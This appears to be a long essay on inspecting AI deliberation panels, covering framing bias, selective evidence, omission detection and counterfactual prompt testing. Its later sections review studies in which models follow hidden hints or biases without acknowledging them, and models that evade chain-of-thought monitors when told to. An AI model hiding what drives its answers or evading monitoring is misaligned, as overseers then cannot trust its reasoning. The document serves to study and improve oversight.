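*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer and left it suffering, and a friend can kill it painlessly. In the first version, the friend is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop him. Anyone with a settled view on whether the deer should be killed should say yes to one question and no to the other.

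Eight models answered no to both questions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1, for example, did it 49% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered yes to both questions in 23% of cases, which is also inconsistent.

Lee and colleagues deliberately picked dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. The average rate of saying "no" to both was about 30% on these dilemmas, compared with 17% on a random selection from the full pool. Doing nothing always meant answering "no", so the rates combine a preference for inaction with any bias towards the word "no".

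They also tried four ways of prompting the models to reason before answering. Asking a model to think step by step, or to state a moral principle first, reduced the share of double noes on average but also produced more double yeses. Asking it to argue against its first answer, or to imagine the reversed situation, increased the share of double noes. These last two sound like steps a careful brief would require, so it isn't safe to assume that such steps work.

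Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5. The 1.35 million trials varied how much the models reasoned. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" may favour the course of action, the word "yes", or whichever option comes first. An ordinary yes-or-no question mixes these together, so Huang varied them separately, and in some trials replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B.

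All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting showed at least one bias. Reversing the question had the largest overall effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, −0.91 on a scale where 0 means no effect and −1 is the maximum. Most of this effect came from a bias towards the word "no", and the rest from a bias towards the option printed last. Huang flags this estimate because it is based on fewer complete sets of answers than planned. Extended reasoning reduced the effect by 0.70.

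GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test when its reasoning was off, with an effect of −0.08. But in the trials with neutral labels, it leaned towards whichever answer endorsed the statement in the question, with an effect of +0.42. More reasoning lowered this to +0.22. Claude Opus 5 did much better, with only small biases at its highest reasoning setting. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones, so a buyer can't infer from a model's release date that its answers will stay the same when a question is reworded.

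Huang found that the bias was concentrated in dilemmas where a model was close to undecided. Reversing the question made little difference when the model strongly favored one answer. This makes the bias less of a concern for easy questions, but people would presumably convene a long deliberation for hard ones, where the considerations are more evenly balanced.

Letting models answer in their own words works better. Huang had models write out their decisions, and other models classified 23,035 of them. Classifiers from two model families agreed 99.3% of the time, and the decisions closely matched the models' separate numerical ratings of the options. A panel that argues in prose may therefore avoid much of the yes-or-no problem. But Huang changed only how models were asked to answer, not the story in the dilemma, so a panel writing in prose might still be swayed by a loaded description of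 what is at stake.

### The answer to the other wording

A deliberation record contains the wording the panel used, but not the answer the panel would have given to a different wording. One panel might recommend a disease-control programme with a certain outcome however that outcome was described. Another might recommend it only if the brief described the outcome as lives saved. If both panels received that brief, their records could match word for word.

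The second panel's arguments won't reveal the wording's influence, because there are good arguments for both programmes. A panel could reasonably write "We should not gamble with 200 lives that we can certainly save" or "We should not accept 400 deaths when we might prevent them all", and the wording influences which of the two occurs to it. A lopsided vote doesn't rule out this influence either, since large majorities of the students chose opposite programmes under the two wordings. To find out whether the wording mattered, somebody has to put the other version to the panel, as a counterfactual prompt does.

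### Lives lost by waiting

The secretariat's full question to the star-settlement panel was how soon humanity should settle other star systems, given the lives lost by waiting. The "lives lost" are those of people who would have been born on other worlds if the ships had left sooner, since a fifty-year delay would not in itself kill anyone.

The secretariat could have described the same people as "the lives gained by going sooner." The panel would then start from the present and count early settlement as a gain. The actual wording makes early settlement the starting point, so the panel counts each decade of delay as a loss. If it responds as the students did, it will take bigger risks to avoid that loss, for instance by sending ships before engineers have proved that the ships work. Nobody has shown that AI panels behave this way, but the tests of yes-or-no questions don't rule it out.

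The word "lost" also implies a moral claim, because people normally use it for someone who has died. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad at all that a possible person never exists, let alone as bad as a death. The phrase is therefore partly a premise, but an inspector won't find it listed with the brief's two assumptions about waiting.

The phrase is also an emphasis frame, because it mentions the harm of waiting but no harm from going, such as the settlers who might die on the way. Adding "lives risked by leaving" to the brief would have given the panel a competing frame of the kind that weakened framing effects in the political experiments. Instead, all the members read the same phrase before six weeks of discussion, and the twenty reruns repeated it.

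An alert inspector may well call the phrase loaded, and with reason, but that doesn't show that the phrase changed the date. The brief also stated that delay causes losses and that people would learn nothing by waiting, so the panel would probably have chosen fifty years even if the question had been neutral. The wording might have mattered a great deal if the panel had been free to weigh the dangers of leaving early against what people could learn by waiting.

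## Selective evidence and why readers miss the gaps

An agenda-setter can ask a neutral question, list every option, and still influence the answer by choosing which evidence goes into the file. In experiments, readers often make too little allowance for missing evidence, even when someone has told them about the gap. Economists have a well-known argument that selecting evidence this way should fail because sensible readers will assume the worst about whatever is missing, but readers in experiments are less suspicious than the argument requires.

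### Why hiding bad news might not work

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed how a party, such as a firm, discloses information others want. They concluded that the firm will disclose everything, however unflattering, if disclosure is truthful and free and everyone knows the firm has the information.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates what economists call unravelling with students who can choose whether to reveal their grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will then assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of those who remain, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the average among silent students falls to 2.45, and students above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until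 employers assume that a silent student has a 2.0, and nobody gains by staying silent.

If readers assumed that any study missing from a deliberation record was as damaging as possible, there would be little reason to worry about selective evidence. The secretariat would include all but the very worst studies, because omitting a milder one would lead readers to suspect something worse.

But disclosure usually has some downside for the sender. Suppose a finding's value to the sender's case is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and disclosing it reduces the sender's payoff by *c*. If the sender withholds everything below some threshold *T*, readers will value silence at *T*/2, the average of what is withheld. At the threshold, the sender must be indifferent between disclosing and withholding, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. If *c* is 0.1, the sender withholds the least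 helpful fifth of findings. For a brief, *c* might represent a page limit or the time it takes to have a study checked.

### When there may be nothing to report

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. His answer was that investors can't be sure a silent manager knows anything. A manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news, because managers without news can't prove they have none.

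To see how much this protects the sender, suppose that evidence exists with probability *p* and, as before, its value is uniform between 0 and 1. A sender who has evidence withholds it if its value is below *t*. Silence then has two possible causes. With probability 1 − *p* there is no evidence, and the best guess about the value is the overall average, ½. With probability *pt* there is evidence and the sender has withheld it, in which case its average value is *t*/2. A reader who understands all this values silence at

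[(1 − *p*) × ½ + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

A sender whose finding is worth exactly *t* must again be indifferent, so this expression equals *t*. Rearranging gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and therefore

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*.

| Chance that evidence exists | Sender withholds findings below | Chance that a silent sender is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
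| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

As *p* approaches 1, *t* approaches 0, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result, but *t* falls slowly. Even when readers are 99% sure that evidence exists, the sender can still suppress the worst 9% of findings.

The readers in this model aren't fooled on average, because they mark silence down by the right amount, but they can't tell the two kinds of silent sender apart. At *p* = 0.75, they assign an honest sender with nothing to report a value of one third instead of one half, and they assign the same value to a sender hiding a disastrous finding.

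Readers also need to know how much evidence there is. Suppose twenty studies exist, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the secretariat puts the three most favourable in the file. These three will average about 0.9. A reader who knows about the other seventeen will ask for them, but one who thinks the three are the whole literature will find the case overwhelming. Checking the citations won't reveal the omission, since all three studies are genuine.

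The theory may overstate how much people withhold. Smith notes that managers release bad news more often than such models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for staying silent. A secretariat that expects to write many briefs might be candid for similar reasons, as long as somebody can later find out what it left out. Parties with opposing interests may also disclose what the other side withholds.

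### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a simple game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender had private information and could either reveal it to a receiver or say nothing. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate.

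Such trust leads the sender to stay silent more often and readers to overestimate the value behind the silence. If *p* is 0.75 and readers treat silence as no news, valuing it at ½, the sender will withhold every finding below ½ instead of only those below ⅓. The true average behind the silence is then 0.35, so readers overestimate it by 0.15.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when receivers got no repeated feedback. Shoppers soon find out what they have bought, which may teach them to be more suspicious, but an assembly that decides once about something irreversible may not learn for centuries what the file lacked.

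The receivers also knew which piece of information the sender was withholding. Readers of a deliberation record don't have that advantage. They can't suspect that a subject is missing from a file of several hundred studies unless they first think of that subject.

### The car that won't start

A 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein suggests how bad people are at noticing omissions. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment. The researchers showed students a fault tree, a branching diagram that engineers use to list the ways something can go wrong. This one listed reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every hundred failures belonged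 to each branch.

Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. This group should have counted those failures under "all other problems" too, raising its share to 46.8%, but the share only about doubled. The group put most of the missing failures under the three branches that were still visible, which now looked much more important. The instructions had warned everyone that the main categories probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

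In a second study, students who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail. Leaving out causes can therefore make the whole problem look smaller, as well as distort each cause's share of it.

Expertise helped little. The researchers repeated the exercise with professional mechanics who averaged about fifteen years of experience. Slovic and colleagues report that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. This suggests that even knowledgeable readers may not spot omissions. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, but they didn't use that knowledge because nothing on the page reminded them to.

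A more charitable explanation is that people might reasonably assume whoever drew the tree included everything important, and so treat a missing branch as evidence that it doesn't matter. Or the categories may be vague, so that people file a missing cause under a branch that remains. For example, a driver might blame the battery for a fault in the starter motor.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested whether people underrate causes missing from a fault tree because they trust its source, because its categories are vague, or simply because the missing causes don't come to mind. They varied how credible the source seemed and found that credibility explained none of the error. Vague categories added to the error when designers couldn't make them precise, but the main problem was that the missing causes didn't come to mind. This is worse for inspectors than a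 credibility problem would have been, because telling readers to distrust whoever compiled the file wouldn't fix it.

### Hearing one side of a lawsuit

Perhaps people would do better if they could not overlook the gap. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore had a union representative arrested for refusing to stop talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest. Some students read the arguments for both sides. Others read the background and the arguments for one side only. Everyone then predicted how many of twenty jurors, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff.

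The researchers made the task about as easy as they could. They repeatedly told the students that the jurors had seen all of the material and that the students were seeing only part of it. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background summary, and anyone could have guessed most of what the other side would say.

Students who read only the plaintiff's side predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, those who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. When actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to nearly five.

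The students also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. One-sided readers gave narrower ranges than those who saw everything (10.4 votes against 11.1), although they should have given wider ones because they had less information. The difference was small, but it appeared again in the video experiment. One-sided readers were also generally less accurate, although those who saw only the defendant's side did as well as those who saw everything.

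Brenner and colleagues think people's confidence depends on how consistent the evidence is. A one-sided file is very consistent because its compiler left out whatever would have contradicted the rest. If they are right, a panel's confidence is a poor guide to whether its evidence was complete.

The bias was greatest when the two sides were evenly matched and both persuasive, and small when the jurors were nearly unanimous. One-sided evidence therefore does the most damage in close cases, which are presumably the ones people would send to a long deliberation.

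### What helps people allow for missing evidence

In a further experiment, Brenner and colleagues reduced the error by asking half of the students, before they predicted the vote, whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. This cut the gap between the one-sided groups' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker, so the error seems to come from not thinking about the other side rather than from thinking badly of it.

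Asking for specific objections can also help. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and estimated how likely it was to be right. At first they were right 62.9% of the time but estimated 72.0%, about nine percentage points too high. They then answered another set of questions after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Their overestimate fell to about three points, both because they were less confident and because they were right slightly more often.

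A follow-up experiment tested the effects of writing reasons for and against an answer separately. People who wrote one reason supporting their answer were as overconfident as before, presumably because they had already thought of it. When people wrote one reason against their answer, their stated probabilities matched the results better, a modest but significant improvement. People who wrote one of each also improved, but that could have been due to chance. Telling people to "consider both sides" may therefore be less effective than telling them to find the best objection.

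People also found it hard to argue against themselves. The researchers had to drop eleven participants who were asked for reasons against their answers but mostly gave reasons in favour.

For fault trees, the corresponding remedy is to have people list further causes before they estimate anything, since those causes don't come to mind otherwise. This can recover causes the mechanics knew but didn't think of, though not causes that none of them had heard of. Such remedies may also backfire with AI systems, as one did when Lee and colleagues had language models argue against their first answers.

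### What language models leave out

A panel of AI systems may add its own gaps to those already in the file. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts misleading output from language models into three kinds. Fabrication is stating something false, such as citing a paper that doesn't exist. Omission is leaving out relevant true information, such as a caveat, a doubt or an alternative. Pragmatic distortion is saying only true things in a way that misleads, for instance by quoting a real source out of context. The classification doesn't depend on intent, so a missing caveat counts as an omission whether the model left it out because of its training or to serve some goal.

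Shi and colleagues then looked at 50 benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. All 50 tested fabrication, but only 18% tested omission, and only three touched on pragmatic distortion, none as its main subject. Fewer benchmarks test omission because the tester has to decide in advance what a good answer would have included, whereas marking an answer for fabrication requires knowing only whether its claims are true.

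Medicine is one of the few fields where testers can identify omissions with some confidence, because clinicians broadly agree on what a patient needs to be told. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm done by what models leave out of medical answers, from 0 to 4. The scores vary a good deal with the subject. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts and Claude Opus averaged zero. In a control scenario, GPT-5.2 scored zero, Opus scored 1 and Llama 4 scored 3. A good overall score is therefore a poor guide to how much a model leaves out on a particular topic.

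Counting missing items can also understate the problem. *Beyond Omission* (2026) compared three models' answers in English and Bengali and found no clear difference in how often they left out critical content. But two of the models did clearly worse in Bengali on measures of how fully the answers met each requirement. A tester who checks only whether an item appears will give full marks to an answer that mentions a safeguard without the condition that triggers it, or a step without the check that should follow.

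There is even less to go on outside medicine. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged models' answers to questions about scholarly papers, and all ten found incomplete answers. One expert complained that an answer about computational limits left out exponential scaling, which caused all the other limitations. A general reader would be unlikely to notice the omission. The experts also found models answering a related question instead of the one asked, as an official might do by filing a complaint about sick children under "emissions monitoring".

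Existing tests are therefore weakest on selective emphasis, on half-mentioned points, and on open questions for which nobody can write the full answer in advance. Moral deliberation involves all of these. (Models can also leave out of their stated reasoning something that influenced their answer, which calls for a different kind of test.)

### AI systems as inspectors

If records are too long for people to read, other AI systems will probably do much of the checking. They are good at finding errors in what a text contains, but in tests so far they have been very poor at finding omissions.

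*AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models can detect omissions by giving them a document and a copy with some text removed, then asking what was missing. The models did poorly, and did worse when less was missing. They improved a lot when the testers marked each gap. One proposed explanation is that language models work by attending to the words in front of them, and a gap contains no words to attend to.

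Those models are now more than a year old, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) found much the same weakness in a more realistic setting. The study looked at software that listens to medical consultations and writes the clinical notes. Companies often check the notes by having another language model compare them with a transcript. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested whether the checking model gave the note with the error a lower score. The checkers did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, depending on how they were set up, but in only 50% to 63% when the error was a missing fact. Guessing would have got 50%.

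Splitting the check into two steps helped, while rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several checks did not. The checker first listed the facts that the transcript established, then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. That is far better than before, but it still missed most of the faulty notes. It also failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when a doctor's conclusion cited an examination finding that the examination section no longer contained.

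In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so difficulty catching omissions may be specific to machines rather than common to all checkers. The mechanics' results don't contradict this, since nobody had asked them to look for gaps.

The successful method depends on the transcript, which the checker uses to work out what the note should contain. A deliberation has no equivalent, so the checker would have to list the considerations itself. Models seem to be worse at writing such lists than at judging individual items. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a short list of words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at saying whether a given word fitted the rule than at listing all the words that did, and their lists were more often too short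 than too long.

Reviewing the lists didn't fix this. Models spotted wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. That ratio probably overstates the difference, because reviewers sometimes flagged errors in perfect lists too. After subtracting those false alarms, the detection rates were about 30% for extra items and 9% for missing ones, and the 9% was not clearly different from zero. If each reviewer removes some items and adds hardly any, more rounds of review will make a list shorter and possibly less complete.

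In most of these tests, models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, the gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on the word lists. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the rule being short enough to apply word by word. When models wrote tests for computer code, where no such rule exists, reasoning helped one model but not another. There is also no short rule for identifying every consideration relevant to settling the stars.

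### No evidence of irreversible harm

The star-settlement panel's evidence file contained hundreds of studies on engines, radiation, crew health and the cost of delay, but none on irreversible harm. Settlers might, for example, wipe out alien microbes before anyone had studied them, or set up societies whose laws no later generation could change.

The assembly could apply Dye's reasoning to this gap. If it thought there was a 75% chance that the secretariat had such a study, it should value the silence at one third instead of one half, and ask some questions. But it would first have to think of irreversible harm, and a thick file on the dangers of space travel gives it little reason to. The panel's own table of risks might list engine failure, illness, supply shortages and "other risks". If the panel is like the students and the mechanics, it will give too little weight to "other risks" and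 too much to the named ones. Because the studies in the file agree with one another, the panel may also be overconfident in its date.

The secretariat may not have hidden anything. Suppose it limited the brief to studies based on measurements from completed missions, which sounds like a sensible standard. Nobody has settled another star system, so no study of the permanent effects of settlement could qualify. Studies of engines and crew health could, because engineers and doctors can learn about those from shorter flights. A rule that looks neutral would then have excluded the side of the argument that matters most if the decision can't be undone.

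The summary might truthfully report that the panel found no evidence of irreversible harm. Most readers would find this reassuring, but it means only that nobody had put such evidence in the file.

Asking the panel to rate the strength of the missing case before choosing a date would take almost no effort. The panel might well answer that the case for waiting was probably strong, which would leave a warning in the record for inspectors. An inspector could also search a library catalogue for work on irreversible harm and compare the results with the file. This would take an afternoon, but the inspector would first have to think of the subject.

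## Counterfactual prompts

A counterfactual prompt is a run in which somebody changes one element of the brief to see whether the conclusion changes. Nobody can tell from the star-settlement record whether the panel would have chosen another date if its file had covered irreversible harm, or if its question had not mentioned lives lost by waiting. The inspectors could find out by making each change and running the panel again. This is the most direct test for steering, but it can only test changes that somebody thinks of making.

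### The procedure

1. Fix the brief. The inspectors keep every word of it, along with the evidence file, the models and their settings. They also decide in advance how to score a conclusion, for instance by whether the panel recommends settlement within fifty years.
2. Run the panel many times from this brief and count how often it reaches the original conclusion.
3. Change one element and leave everything else alone.
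4. Run the panel from the changed brief many times.
5. Compare the two counts.

Without the second step, a difference in conclusion between one run of each version shows very little. If a panel reaches its usual conclusion 92% of the time, two runs from the same brief will end in different conclusions about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08).

Suppose the inspectors doubt the premise that waiting yields no knowledge. They run the panel a hundred times from the original brief, and 92 runs recommend settling within fifty years. They then delete the premise and run it another hundred times, and 55 runs recommend the same. The difference is 37 percentage points, and its standard error is

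√(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 to 48 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Without the premise, fifty years is still the more common answer, but 55 out of 100 is hard to distinguish from an even split. Someone who looked only at the majority would miss this change. The assembly thought its recommendation was firm, but most of that firmness came from one sentence in the brief.

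Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 92% to 87%, the inspectors would need nearly 600 runs of each version. They could do the runs in parallel, but about 1,200 six-week deliberations would need a lot of computing. Shorter deliberations would need less, but their results might not apply to the full one.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. If the inspectors try forty harmless variations and flag any difference that is significant at the 5% level, they should expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 flags by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. The inspectors can guard against this by dividing the 5% by forty, so that a difference must be about 3.2 standard errors from zero instead of two. Or they can repeat each flagged test with fresh runs of both versions, after which only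 about 0.1 false alarms should remain on average. The 37-point difference would easily pass either check.

The secretariat could also use false alarms as an excuse. If two of forty tests fail, it can truthfully reply that chance alone would produce about two failures. Repeating the two tests would show whether the failures were due to chance.

### Which changes should matter

The right response to a change depends on what the change is. The table gives some changes worth trying on the star-settlement brief.

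| Change | Example | What should happen to the fifty-year answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral rewording | Replace "lives lost by waiting" with "the effect of timing on how many people will live" | No change |
| Reversed order | List the latest date first | No change |
| Deleted option | Remove 25 years, which the panel rejected | No change |
| Added option | Allow uncrewed probes only for the next century | It may lose to the new option |
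| Negated premise | State that waiting will yield useful knowledge | It should lose support |
| Added evidence | Include studies of irreversible harm | It may lose support but shouldn't gain any |
| "How" to "whether" | Ask whether humanity should settle other systems at all | It may give way to "no" |

Software testers use a similar distinction. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to programs that judge whether text is positive or negative. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. Google's commercial program failed 20.8% of these tests. In a directional expectation test, the tester knows which way the answer should move, or at least which way it shouldn't. For example, adding an insult such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive,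 but Google's program rated the tweet more positive in 34.6% of such tests.

If a panel fails an invariance test, something irrelevant has influenced it. The inspectors can call this a defect without having a view on settling the stars, since the right date doesn't depend on the order of a list under any view. But they first have to make sure that the change was irrelevant, which is hard to judge for pairs such as "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". It would help to have people who don't know the results judge whether the two versions mean the same thing.

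A responsiveness test checks whether the conclusion changes in response to information that should be able to change it. Suppose the inspectors add studies of irreversible harm and 92 runs out of 100 still recommend fifty years. The panel may have weighed the studies and found them weak, started from premises that prevented them from changing its conclusion, or ignored them. The record is useful here because it will show whether the panel discussed the studies and why it set them aside.

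Deleting a premise and negating it test different things. A panel with no premise about waiting will rely on its own opinion, which may be that waiting teaches people little. Deleting the premise would then change nothing, although a panel told that waiting is informative might choose a much later date. If even negating the premise has no effect, the panel's choice probably doesn't depend on it.

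Changing "how soon" to "whether" makes the answers hard to compare, because the answer to the first question is a date and the answer to the second is yes or no. The inspectors need a score that fits both, such as whether the panel recommends that the assembly consent to a departure within fifty years.

### What reading misses

Much of the evidence for this method comes from research on whether language models disclose what influenced their answers. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers add something to the prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the working mentions the addition. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, calls such tests interventions.

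In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models biased prompts, for example by putting the correct answer in the same position in every worked example. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the models wrote detailed justifications for their wrong answers.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in 2025 by inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that included it, so a longer chain of thought is not a sign of candour.

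Young repeated the test on twelve models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six hints. The share of influential hints that each model acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures are approximate, since three methods of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Checking only the final answers would have missed more than half of these cases, which is a good reason to keep the working in a deliberation record. In 11.8% of cases, neither the working nor the answer mentioned the hint.

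Most of these hints were rather artificial. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, used casual remarks that could easily appear in a brief. They gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and recorded what each model normally chose. They then added a remark that favoured a different choice, such as a mention that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. The models switched in 31% to 53% of cases. Another model, told exactly which remark to look for, read the reasoning behind each switch and detected the remark's influence only 16% of the time on average.

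Telling the models to concentrate on practical factors such as price and timing barely reduced how often they switched, but detection fell to 5%. A brief that tells a panel to ignore irrelevant details may therefore remove those details from the record without removing their influence.

Reading worked much better on some tasks. When the models chose which software library to use in a program, the reader caught 93% of the switches. Duzan and Stickland point out that for the Claude models the reader had only a summary of their reasoning, so the full text might have revealed more.

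An influence can also be too small to show up in any one case. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for such influences automatically. For example, a language model reads a few loan applications and proposes features that might affect the decision. The program then writes two versions of each application that differ in one feature, and counts the pairs in which the decision changes. If the feature has no influence, those decisions should favor each version about equally often.

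Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When changing the applicant's religion changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one response but said creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. An inspector who read only one of these responses would probably have found it reasonable.

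Arcuschin and colleagues tested the program by secretly instructing a model to favour or penalise certain features without saying so. The program detected 34 of the 40 biases.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from moral reasoning. A vehicle can continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is respectable, and nothing in the first answer suggests that the model would drop it. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

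The overall results are more favourable to reading explanations. Other models predicted how 18 models would answer slightly altered questions, with and without seeing the explanations of the original answers. Seeing the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the altered question wrong. A written reason is therefore evidence of what a model would do in another case, but the inspectors still need to test that case.

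*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these studies judge models too harshly, since a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be right, but an inspector who has only the written reasoning still won't learn about the hint.

The reasoning of the newest models may also be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but that in Anthropic's evaluations, unfaithful reasoning became less common in its more powerful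 models. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that publishes a comprehensive set of monitorability tests. Counterfactual prompts avoid part of this difficulty because they compare a model's conclusions, so they can work even if the model doesn't give an honest account of its reasons.

The panel can openly cite the premises in a brief, unlike these hints. Readers of the star-settlement record can see that the panel assumed waiting yields no knowledge, but not that this assumption makes a 37-point difference.

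### The list of tests is an agenda

Whoever chooses which variations to run can steer the inspection in the same way that the secretariat steered the panel. Suppose the secretariat commissions forty tests, all of which reword the question or rearrange the dates. It can then announce that the conclusion held in all forty, even though it never tried adding the option of sending probes or asking whether to go at all.

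Testers can check everything in the brief by deleting one sentence at a time, so a brief of sixty sentences takes sixty tests. They can do the same with every option, premise and study in the file. No such procedure exists for additions, which testers have to think of themselves, so counterfactual prompts are much better at finding out whether something in the brief matters than at finding what is missing from it.

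A structured list helps people think of more tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave some language-software specialists a grid that listed abilities, such as handling negation, down the side and types of test across the top. These specialists wrote about twice as many tests as those without the grid and found almost three times as many bugs. A grid for deliberations might have rows for affected groups, time periods, possible failures and people with a claim to decide. Anyone filling in the last row for the star-settlement brief would soon notice that nobody had asked who had the authority to decide.

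AI systems can also propose variations. The program built by Arcuschin and colleagues rediscovered gender and race biases that earlier researchers had found by hand, and it found others that those researchers had not tested, such as a preference for formally written loan applications. But Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't detect a bias that its model doesn't propose. That model may also share the panel's blind spots.

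The best reply is probably to let outsiders add tests, especially people who dislike the conclusion. A delegation that wanted to ask "whether" could submit that one change without writing a rival brief. This makes the list of tests harder for any one party to control, but it will still omit any change that nobody thinks of.

### Premises that cover for one another

Changing one element at a time can miss elements that have the same effect. Suppose the panel will recommend fifty years if the brief contains either the phrase about lives lost or the premise that delay causes loss. Deleting only one of them has no effect because the other remains. Separate tests would therefore suggest that neither matters, even though the recommendation depends on at least one of them being present.

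Testing every combination becomes impossible as the number of elements grows. If the inspectors can keep or drop each of ten elements, there are 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. With forty elements, there are about a trillion combinations. Mayne and colleagues criticise most earlier tests of explanations for changing only one concept at a time, which can't show how considerations interact. Their own tests allowed up to two features of a case to differ.

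A factorial design is a good partial answer. Before each run, the inspectors toss a coin for each of the ten elements to decide whether to keep or drop it. After 400 runs, each element has been present about 200 times and absent about 200 times, so the same runs test all ten. The standard error of each element's estimated effect is at most about 5 percentage points. Testing the elements separately, with 100 runs for each change and 100 for the original brief, would take 1,100 runs and give standard errors of up to about 7 points.

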